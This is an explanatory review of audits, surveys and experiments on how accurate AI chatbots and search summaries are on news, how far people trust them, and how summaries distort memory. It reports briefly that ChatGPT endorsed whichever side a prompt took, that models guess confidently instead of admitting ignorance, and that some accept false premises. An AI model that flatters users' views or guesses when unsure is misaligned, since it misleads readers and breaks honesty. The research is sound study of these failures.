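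Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions did far worse when the questions contained a false premise. Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro about 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 only 19%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Claude noticed 78% of the falsehoods, compared with 59% for Grok, but often chose a wrong option anyway, so its score understates how well it spotted them. If the warning appeared in the answer, a reader would at least know that something was wrong with the question. Because the falsehoods were artificial, the results show more about how the models can fail than about how often they fail in ordinary use. Still, AI Overviews showed the same weakness with conspiratorial searches, and here an innocent mistake could trigger it.

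### Election answers, from 0% to 90%

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a startup whose chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. The startup put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and published the results in May 2026. AI models graded the answers, after Forum AI adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many errors were small, such as a stock price off by a few dollars, but some were larger. Gemini put the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports errors in 44% of the answers about breaking news,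 compared with 26% of those about settled topics.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained a factual error. The 90% of election answers that failed also include those that leaned to one political side or relied on poor sources. So at least 54% of election answers failed even though graders found no factual error in them.

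Some of those failures matter, such as Claude citing Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has. A reader can get the right answer from such a page, but there is no good reason to cite it. Political lean is harder to grade because reasonable people disagree about what counts as neutral. Forum AI's most convincing evidence comes from two opposite prompts, which avoid this problem. One stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT endorsed whichever view the prompt expressed, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both views without endorsing either.

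The grading leaves some doubt about the exact rates. If the AI graders disagreed with the experts on 14% of their accuracy verdicts, a measured error rate of 9% could differ noticeably from the true rate. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

States United, an American nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's search AI more practical questions, such as how to register to vote and when the primary is. In autumn 2025 it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. It repeated the test in January and February 2026 and found no factual errors in 402 responses, according to its report *AI and Elections* (2026).

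That is real progress, although around February 2 Google began to answer many of the election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statement that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers and also had no errors. But it left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall. States United would have reported a very different result if it had counted an incomplete list of candidates as an error.

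### Claims already under suspicion

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models on deliberately hard material. Just before publishing an article about a claim, its reporters asked each model a neutral question about it. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT placed a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

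Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its results can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they do show how answers changed after it published its article. The models often gave corrected answers that cited the article, as all of them did with the Ryanair picture. Some kept repeating the error, however, and Grok made a new one while correcting another. It withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then stated that he was not the mayor.

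Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for software developers, and said that Gemini had consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. The first point is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. The retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had been in touch, when Gemini could find published fact checks. It therefore doesn't show whether Gemini could answer correctly before those fact checks existed.

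NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, also tests chatbots with false claims. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes tests using three kinds of imagined user, one of whom is trying to spread the falsehood. This helps find weak safeguards, but it should produce higher failure rates than ordinary questions would. In 2025, Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of its answers, and Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

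Chatbots did better in August 2026, when the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots mostly debunked the other claims too, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Results for chatbots may therefore not apply to the summaries that people see without asking for them.

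### One answer under three schemes

An invented example shows how much depends on the scoring. Somebody asks why the library in Harwick has closed, and an assistant replies, "The council closed Harwick library on Tuesday after a burst pipe flooded the ground floor, the Harwick Gazette reports." The library closed on Monday evening, but everything else in the answer is right. The assistant names the newspaper but gives no link.

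| Scheme | What it judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Whether the model picks "burst pipe" from five causes | Correct |
| EBU, accuracy only | Whether a mistake could materially mislead a reader | Minor issue |
| EBU, any significant issue | Accuracy, sourcing and the other criteria together | Significant issue, because there is no link |
| Forum AI, accuracy | Whether the answer contains any verifiable factual error | Error, because the day is wrong |

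A hundred answers like this one would give a failure rate of 0% in the first two rows and 100% in the last two. Adding a link to the Gazette's article would satisfy the EBU's journalists but not Forum AI's graders, and correcting the day would satisfy the graders but not the journalists. None of these schemes is unreasonable. The answer is good for someone who only wants to know why the library is shut, but an editor would have to correct it before printing it.

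### Why the published rates differ

The main results, in the order in which the researchers collected the answers, look like this:

| Study | Answers collected | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first round | December 2024 | Any significant issue | 51% |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | Significant accuracy issue | 20% |
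| States United | January and February 2026 | Factual error about voting | 0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Wrong choice from five options | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | April 2026 | Wrong answer without options | About 30% |
| Forum AI | By May 2026 | Any factual error, all topics | About 30% |
| Forum AI | By May 2026 | Any error, political lean or poor source, elections only | 90% |

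The audits in the table differ too much to show a trend. The 30% for open answers in 2026 is higher than the EBU's 20% for accuracy in 2025, but the Stanford team asked for obscure details from that day's articles, while many of the EBU's questions had answers that had been on the web for months. The two 30% figures also count different errors. One counts answers that got the single requested fact wrong, and the other counts answers with a mistake anywhere in them.

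Judging whole answers also penalizes long ones, as it did with the browser summaries, so differences in length may explain part of the gap Forum AI found between ChatGPT and Claude.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking. Grok came second of six in the Stanford test and last of four in Forum AI's. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the weakest of the five leading models in the Stanford test, while ChatGPT was easily the most accurate in Forum AI's. OpenAI had released newer models between the two tests, which may explain part of ChatGPT's rise. But a chatbot that is good at finding one fact may also add a lot of unreliable detail when it can write a longer answer. Someone choosing an assistant based on one of these rankings could easily pick the wrong one for their purpose.

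Graders differ in strictness even when they follow the same rules. Among the EBU's sets of answers, the rate of significant issues ranged from 26% to 67%. With roughly 120 answers in each set, chance alone would put most of the rates between about 36% and 54%. The assistants probably do worse in some languages than in others, but some of the journalists may also have graded more strictly. The EBU warns against using its data to compare countries.

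Results can also depend on which version of a product the researchers used. The EBU tested the free consumer products, whereas the Stanford team and Full Fact used the models through developer APIs. OpenAI complained that Full Fact had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience, and the same objection applies to GPT-5's poor results in the Stanford study. A company can change the instructions, the search system or the model behind its app without changing the name that users see.

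The people running these tests have interests of their own. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. One of them, Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Their concern about false attribution is legitimate, but it helps explain why sourcing counts for so much in their total. Forum AI presents itself as an independent check on the AI companies, and alarming results attract attention to its benchmark. The AI companies want people to trust their products. The best protection is to publish enough detail for others to recount the results. The EBU did this, so readers can take Gemini's sourcing out of its headline figure.

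### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Assistants could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, but they did so less often during 2025. They refused 3% of the questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the EBU study. The EBU report also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Some of the new answers were confidently wrong. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

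OpenAI researchers quoted by the EBU say models guess rather than admit ignorance partly because of how developers train and test them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. If the test instead deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. The main Stanford test didn't deduct points for wrong answers and had no "don't know" option, so a model couldn't improve its score by being cautious.

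Web search reduces the need to guess, but searches can fail. In the Stanford test, failure to find anything relevant was the largest single cause of error. When this happens, the reader may get either a notice that the search found nothing useful or an answer based on a guess.

States United found that ChatGPT usually handled one question well. When asked for the closest polling place in a state, it mentioned the official election website in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for the other questions. A chatbot can't identify the right polling place without the voter's address, so it mostly has to refer the voter to a source that can. A model that has found no reliable report of a news event could also refer the reader to another source, but it doesn't have to.

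## Surveys and browsing records on trust and checking

A false summary does less harm if readers doubt it, and less still if they check it before acting on it or sharing it. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people what they believe and do, but browsing records suggest that people check sources much less often than they say.

Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes.

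### Trust among users and non-users of chatbots

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences around the world every year for its Digital News Report. In 2026, 10% of respondents had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was highest among the youngest respondents, at 17%. The UK had the lowest rate of any country surveyed, at 4%, according to the institute's podcast on the findings, *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026).

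Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots (6% in the UK), while 37% trusted most news most of the time. *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, puts trust at 32% for news found through search engines and 22% for news on social media.

However, about nine in ten of the people surveyed for the 20% figure don't get news from chatbots. Among those who do, 44% trusted it, compared with 17% of everyone else. The overall figure is therefore close to the non-users' figure (0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17 ≈ 20).

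The same numbers imply that about 22% of people who trust chatbots for news use them for it each week, compared with 7% of people who don't trust them. Countries with more trust in chatbots for news also tend to have more use. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* shows that differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use between countries.

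Chatbot users may trust chatbots more because they have tried them, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to try them, and those who catch one in a bad mistake may stop using it. Users' higher trust also doesn't show that chatbots are accurate. Most of the errors in the audits were plausible, and a user who doesn't open the source will seldom discover them.

### Trust in AI search answers

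People choose to open a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears whether or not they want one. The Digital News Report's questions about chatbots did not cover search answers, but an earlier survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* did. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025.

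Across the six countries, 54% of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Half of those people, or about 27% of everyone surveyed, trusted such answers. Another 19% of respondents didn't know whether they had seen one. Some of them had probably read an AI answer without recognizing it, and they would have had little reason to treat it with special care.

Among people who had seen AI answers, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. People who trusted the answers were more likely to click: 46% said they did so always or often, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. Given the overall figure of 33%, about 20% of people with no opinion either way would also have clicked always or often.

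The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more about a topic rather than to check the answer, or that they may come to trust the answers because they click and find that the sources agree. Another possibility is that some respondents are enthusiastic about most things and choose the positive end of every scale. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because respondents answered only once and the researchers didn't vary what they saw.

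Many respondents, explaining their views in their own words, said they valued speed, and one wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". The institute compares this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough instead of searching for the best. Many also said they were more careful about health and politics, treating the AI answer as a first pass and then looking at other sources. The institute did not count how many actually did so.

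It makes sense for readers to check answers more carefully when a mistake could do serious harm, as with medical questions, but these topics don't necessarily have the most mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, claims about health and politics had far better support than claims about the weather.

### Whom people blame for an error

The BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 in May 2025 for the BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*. The BBC published the results that October, on the same day as the broadcasters' audit of AI assistants. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. A passage quoted in the blog post *Fake (AI) News* reports this finding more strongly, as a third of adults trusting AI "completely", a word that does not appear in the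 BBC's announcement.

In the survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, according to *Fake (AI) News*. People hold both news providers and AI developers responsible, even when the AI assistant alone made the mistake. Press Gazette reports that 36% thought AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of their products' output.

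Blaming the outlet is understandable when its name is on the mistake, as it was on Apple's false "BBC News" alert. It is odder that survey respondents would blame the outlet even after being told that the error was in an AI summary. Some may assume that the AI copied the mistake from the article, or that a publisher should be able to prevent misuse of its work. Either way, the AI company takes only part of the blame for its own error, which weakens its incentive to fix it.

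However, the 42% figure reflects people's predictions of their own reactions, which people are not very good at making, and "less" could mean much less or only slightly less. The BBC also had an interest in the result. Experiments that show people real errors measure the damage better.

### Why trust ranges from 6% to 72%

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) expanded the six-country survey to nine countries. YouGov collected the responses between August 14 and September 28, 2026, according to notes on the report at fg-zettelkasten, a research website. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI search answers in the past week. In the original six countries, 9% used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

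Among people who used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers. The figure in the Digital News Report a few months earlier was 44%, but the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. The table compares the main trust figures.

| Subject of the question | Who answered | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots | UK respondents, 2026 | 6% |
| News from AI chatbots | All respondents worldwide, 2026 | 20% |
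| AI's ability to produce accurate summaries | UK adults, 2025 | Just over a third |
| News from AI chatbots | People who use chatbots for news, 2026 | 44% |
| AI answers in search results | People who had recently seen one, six countries, 2025 | 50% |
| AI's answers about news | People who use AI for news, nine countries, 2026 | 72% |

Trust rises as the question moves from news chatbots in general to answers that people have seen for themselves. The gap between the two UK rows is especially large, although both describe UK adults surveyed less than a year apart. "News from chatbots" may make people think of a machine replacing journalists, while an "accurate summary" sounds like a modest task. Different rows of this table could be used to argue that the public rejects AI news or that it trusts AI too much.

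The notes at fg-zettelkasten report a survey in which people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were slightly less likely to use or trust AI, after the researchers controlled for awareness of the products. Knowledge of AI's limitations drove the difference. The survey doesn't show whether teaching people about those limitations would change their habits.

### Do 4% or 42% of people click through?

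The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 is the source of two very different figures for clicking from chatbots to news sources. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, and among those users the figure is 42%, as GIJN reports. The two figures are consistent, because 42% of 9% is about 4%.

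Some coverage missed this distinction. PPC Land presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which makes them look about ten times less likely to click than they say they are. The Decoder described the figure correctly in the body of its article, but wrote in the key points at the top that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while "only 4 percent regularly click through". Most readers would assume both numbers describe users.

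The gap between the correct figures, 4% and 19%, mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. It doesn't show that chatbot users click less than search users. If half of all respondents used search for news, a share chosen only for illustration, then 19% of all respondents would be 38% of search users, slightly below the 42% for chatbot users.

National figures need even more care. In the UK, 1% of respondents said they click regularly and 4% use chatbots for news, which suggests that about a quarter of users click regularly. Because both numbers are rounded, the true share could be from about 11% to 43%. In South Korea, where 8% click and 14% use chatbots, the share is more than half.

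Some chatbot users click through for reasons other than checking. The most common reason was to get more detail (51%), while 44% wanted to verify the news and 43% wanted to find out about the source, according to figures in The Decoder. Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to give the last two reasons, which suggests some people treat chatbots with suspicion.

Some checking doesn't show up in records of clicks. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This could help someone who has never heard of an outlet, but they then have to trust the chatbot instead of the outlet. It would not have helped with Gemini's invented links to NRK, because NRK is a reliable source.

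### What browsing records show

People may misreport how often they check sources, either because they forget or because they know that checking is the responsible answer. The Pew Research Center, an American research organization, avoided both problems by recording what people did. Its researchers Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb analyzed the Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

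The Reuters Institute described its 2025 survey as broadly in line with Pew's tracking data. Both suggest that most people don't usually click the links, but the click rates are hard to reconcile. In the survey, 33% said they always or often click. Even if they did so only a quarter of the time and nobody else ever clicked, about 8% of visits would include a click, eight times the share Pew recorded.

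Part of the gap may come from what people counted. The 8% in this example happens to match Pew's figure for ordinary results, so some respondents may have had in mind any click from the page. The survey also counts each person once, while Pew's data counts each visit, so someone who searches fifty times a day has fifty times the weight of someone who searches once. If frequent searchers click less often, the rate per visit will be lower than the rate for a typical person. Still, at Pew's rate, someone who saw twenty AI summaries in a month would have only about an 18% chance of clicking a cited source even once, which is hard to reconcile with a third of people doing so regularly.

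The difference between 15% and 8% in Pew's comparison mixes any effect of AI summaries on clicks with differences in what people were looking for. Xu and colleagues found that Google shows the summaries much more often for searches phrased as questions. A person who asks how many countries are in NATO needs one number and might not have clicked anything even without a summary, whereas a person who types the name of a newspaper probably wants to visit it. The summaries may well reduce clicks, but Pew's comparison does not prove that they halve the number.

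The 1% may also understate how many people reached a cited source. Most sites cited in AI Overviews also appear on the first page of results, so a reader could have reached them through an ordinary link. But even if every click on an ordinary result was an attempt to check the summary, readers made no check from that page in at least 91% of visits. They could still have checked it by going straight to a news site, or recognized the answer from earlier reading.

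Google argued in a legal dispute that people can verify the sources of a false AI answer. The Decoder replies, "They could. But they don't," and points to the low click rates. The 4% figure it cites is weak support because most of the people it covers don't use chatbots for news. Pew's 1% is much better evidence because it comes from actual visits to the product in question.

However, Pew's records cover all kinds of searches, and people may behave differently with news. Google also limits AI Overviews for news. When the Reuters Institute searched from the UK in 2026 for the latest on the Iran war, Google showed a row of news stories instead of an AI Overview, though it did produce overviews for background questions. Pew's figures may therefore reflect how people treat an explanation of a conflict more than how they treat a report of last night's attack.

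### Relying on a summary without trusting it

Stated trust is the level of trust a person reports in a survey. Reliance is using a summary to form a belief or make a decision without checking it. The two often go together, but a person can rely on an answer they would not call trustworthy. For example, someone in Harwick who reads in an AI search answer that the library is closed on Tuesday may stay at home without checking, then say the next day that they neither trust nor distrust such answers.

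In the Digital News Report, only 44% of people who use chatbots for news said they trusted them. Some of the others may check everything, but the reasons people give for using AI point to convenience. Simon reports that in the 2026 survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason and 56% liked being able to converse, while only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

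Stated trust is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will keep using a chatbot or check its summaries. If a chatbot became less accurate, people who use it because it is fast might keep using it even as their opinion of it fell. Other readers may say in a survey that they trust AI summaries because most are fine, yet still open the article when the subject matters to them.

Relying on a summary without checking it isn't always a mistake. If one answer in ten is wrong and each check takes a minute, a reader who checks everything needs about ten minutes to find each error. That is worth the time for a voting deadline but not for a cinema listing. Ideally, readers would check more often when a summary is likely to be wrong or when an error would have serious consequences. Researchers can use surveys to find out whether people think they do this, but Pew's records can't confirm it, because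 they show whether somebody clicked and not whether the summary was right.

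## Experiments on how readers respond to summaries, errors and labels

Unlike browsing records, experiments can measure what people believe after reading a summary. Researchers randomly choose who sees an error, a label or a link, then compare the groups. The drawback is that participants are usually paid to read a whole paragraph or page, whereas people may glance at a phone alert for a second while doing something else.

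### A stop sign remembered as a yield sign

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary can change people's memory of something they saw themselves. Instead of news, participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. A day or two later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-option questions.

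SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that, among the 328 adults who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants hadn't simply forgotten the video, as 96.6% correctly remembered whether it took place by day or at night.

The gap of about 39 points combines the harm from the wrong summary with the help from the right one. If the same share of people in each group followed the summary and everyone else relied on memory, the two scores imply that 39% followed the summary and the others remembered the sign correctly 73% of the time. The wrong summary would then have lowered the score by about 28 points and the right one raised it by about 10. Some of the people who followed the summary may have had no memory of the sign and made a reasonable guess, rather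 than formed a false memory.

The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. The misleading summary did about as much damage either way, and people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI offered "zero cognitive defense", which is a little too strong. If the four groups had about 82 people each, chance could hide a difference of up to 15 points between the two groups that read misleading summaries. The experiment might therefore have missed the effect if telling readers about the AI protected one in ten of them, but not if it protected most of them.

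The researchers also wrote the sign errors themselves and inserted them into AI-written text. When they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize the videos, 19 of the 20 summaries left out that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary replaces one detail with another, but not whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it.

It is unclear whether a false news alert would have a larger or smaller effect. Someone who reads an alert about a distant event has no memory of it to check against, so they should accept a false version more easily than these participants, who had seen the accident. But the AI summaries ran to at least 300 words, and people may barely notice a single line on a locked phone. Sim and colleagues' participants also took the memory test straight after reading the summary, which probably made the effect larger. According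 to SmarterArticles, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 that false details distorted memory more when people read them just before a test than just after the event.

### Looking for errors works better than knowing about AI

A similar experiment used only text, which makes it closer to news. In Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues' *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. If the same holds for news, a false alert could do the most damage among readers who feel loyal to the publisher named on it.

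Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, active error monitoring and watching the officer's body-camera footage, and both largely worked. They probably did better than a statement about AI because they give people a way to find the particular mistake, rather than only warning that there might be one. Someone glancing at a news summary is unlikely to do either, since few people monitor their lock screen for errors and most readers of a summary don't open the article, which is the closest equivalent to the footage.

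Talking with a chatbot may do more harm than reading. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, a psychology news site, misleading chatbots produced more false memories than any other condition and left people less confident in their accurate memories. The researchers tested memory immediately, so it isn't clear how long the effects lasted.

However, accurate AI summaries can teach people more than human-written texts do. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing AI-written summaries of historical events with experts' blog posts and Wikipedia articles. People who read the AI text scored higher on knowledge tests, whether or not they knew that AI had written it. When a text is easy to learn from, readers presumably learn its errors just as easily, so the same quality may explain both these results and those of the memory experiments.

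### Influence without a false statement

A summary can also change opinions by what it emphasizes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025; not the team that audited AI Overviews) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw none.

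Summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations, and those that stressed harms moved them by 0.27. The average person who read about benefits had a more favorable view than about 60% of the control group. Only the harm summaries clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who trusted AI, but the effect of the harm summaries on attitudes did not clearly depend on trust.

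These pages looked much like real search results, so the findings should apply fairly well to AI Overviews. They apply less well to phone alerts, which are too short to present an argument. Position on the page mattered only a little. Moving a summary from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations for harms and 0.10 for benefits, and the increase for benefits could be due to chance. A notification summary sits on top of the alerts it condenses, but that position alone probably doesn't make it much more persuasive.

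People may not notice this influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and mostly sided with the reviews when the two disagreed. Yet the AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it first, and some people were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. This gap between stated trust and reliance, observed in a controlled setting, is a problem for labels meant to make people skeptical, because these participants were already skeptical and the summaries still influenced them.

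### General distrust and better discrimination

A label may lower readers' belief in everything that carries it, which is general distrust, or it may widen the gap between their belief in true summaries and their belief in false ones, which is better discrimination. The table illustrates the difference with invented belief ratings from 0 to 100.

| What readers see | Belief in true summaries | Belief in false summaries | Gap |
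|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| A label that spreads general distrust | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A label that improves discrimination | 70 | 30 | 40 |

An experiment that shows people only false summaries can't distinguish these two labels, because both reduce belief. The difference matters most when errors are rare. If 95 summaries in 100 are true, general distrust that lowers belief by 10 points does so for 95 true summaries and only five false ones. This does more good than harm only if believing a false summary is more than 19 times as harmful as doubting a true one. That may be the case for an alert that names an innocent man as a murderer, but surely not for a football score.

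### Early experiments on AI labels

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments that measured the distinction directly, though they are now mainly of historical interest. They involved 4,976 American and British participants, and the first took place in 2023. Participants saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. ChatGPT had written half the headlines.

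Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether it was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. This small effect is an example of general distrust, as in the table's second row. Labeling false headlines as "false" lowered their ratings by 9.33 points. That label helps readers tell true headlines from false ones, but only because someone has already checked them, and a company that knew which of its AI summaries were false could withdraw them instead.

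The second experiment tested why the AI label put people off. The label had this effect when Altay and Gilardi described AI as choosing the topic and writing the whole article, or gave no explanation, but not when they said AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. Without an explanation, people had evidently assumed full automation. That assumption was often wrong for the headlines in the experiment, but it is right for notification summaries, which no editor reads before they appear. A short headline is also the closest of these formats to an alert. The main difference is that the experiment asked people to judge accuracy, which a phone's owner has no particular reason to do.

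*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on a whole article in mid-2024. The 3,861 participants were a random sample of British adults, so the results generalize more easily than those from volunteers on a survey site. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

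The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in the policy but didn't change how much they supported it. Readers can therefore become slightly more skeptical of a text without changing their opinion of its subject, much as they did in *First Impressions*. The experiment had no false version of the article, so it can't show whether the label helped readers tell accurate text from false text.

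Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging to perceived accuracy. The penalty may therefore have shrunk since 2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about generative AI.

### Labels in 2026

Recent experiments have tested what a disclosure should say and whether readers need one. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 readers with some training or experience in computing or statistics, most of whom had doctorates or were working towards them. The readers rated abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one that a small language model wrote from the full paper, and an edit of the original by the same model. One group learned the source of each version,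 and the other had to guess.

The readers who guessed felt confident but could not reliably tell the versions apart. Their beliefs about authorship still affected their judgments of clarity and credibility, and they generally preferred writing they believed was human. When grouped by actual authorship, the edited abstracts got the best ratings and the fully AI-written ones the worst. The ratings covered quality and trust, not whether the abstracts matched the papers, so the study shows a bias about authorship but provides little evidence of how well readers find errors. It also suggests that phone owners need a label to know who wrote an alert, because if specialists can't recognize AI text in a whole abstract, anyone is unlikely to recognize it in ten words.

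*Label Over Logic?* (2026) had each of its 505 American participants judge news comments with and without logical fallacies, so it can separate distrust from the ability to tell good arguments from bad. The comments had either no label or one of four labels (human, AI or one of two combinations). As the title indicates, such labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than language models' judgments.

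*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to the choice newsrooms face. It varied how much detail a news article gave about its use of AI. Participants read 12 short articles on politics and lifestyle in a laboratory over three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, 16 people saw a one-line disclosure at the top of each article, and 18 saw a longer one that described the AI's tasks, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

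| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles for which people asked to see the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

A one-line disclosure of AI use seems to have reduced trust in the outlet very little. A longer disclosure reduced trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, though about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. The longer version may have lowered trust by drawing more attention to the AI, or because its promise of human review reminded people that mistakes happen.

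The groups were so small that even large differences could be due to chance, and the fall in subscriptions from 50% to 28% narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Everyone also read the articles without disclosures before those with them. To see a source, participants had to use a token, and they believed their tokens were limited. Eight said they used one because they had reached the last article. If they meant the last article in the experiment, which always had a disclosure, this would inflate the apparent effect of disclosures on checking. Interest in the topic was a more common reason for asking to see a source than doubt. The token also showed only the name of the news organization and the headline of the original story, which isn't enough to verify an article.

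Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people and instructed them to read the disclosures, yet six (15%) said afterwards that they had missed or skipped them in at least one session. The researchers removed this result from their analysis, but it may be their most useful one for judging disclosures on phones. The participants were in a quiet laboratory with the notice at the top of the page, and people would presumably miss a footer on a lock screen more often.

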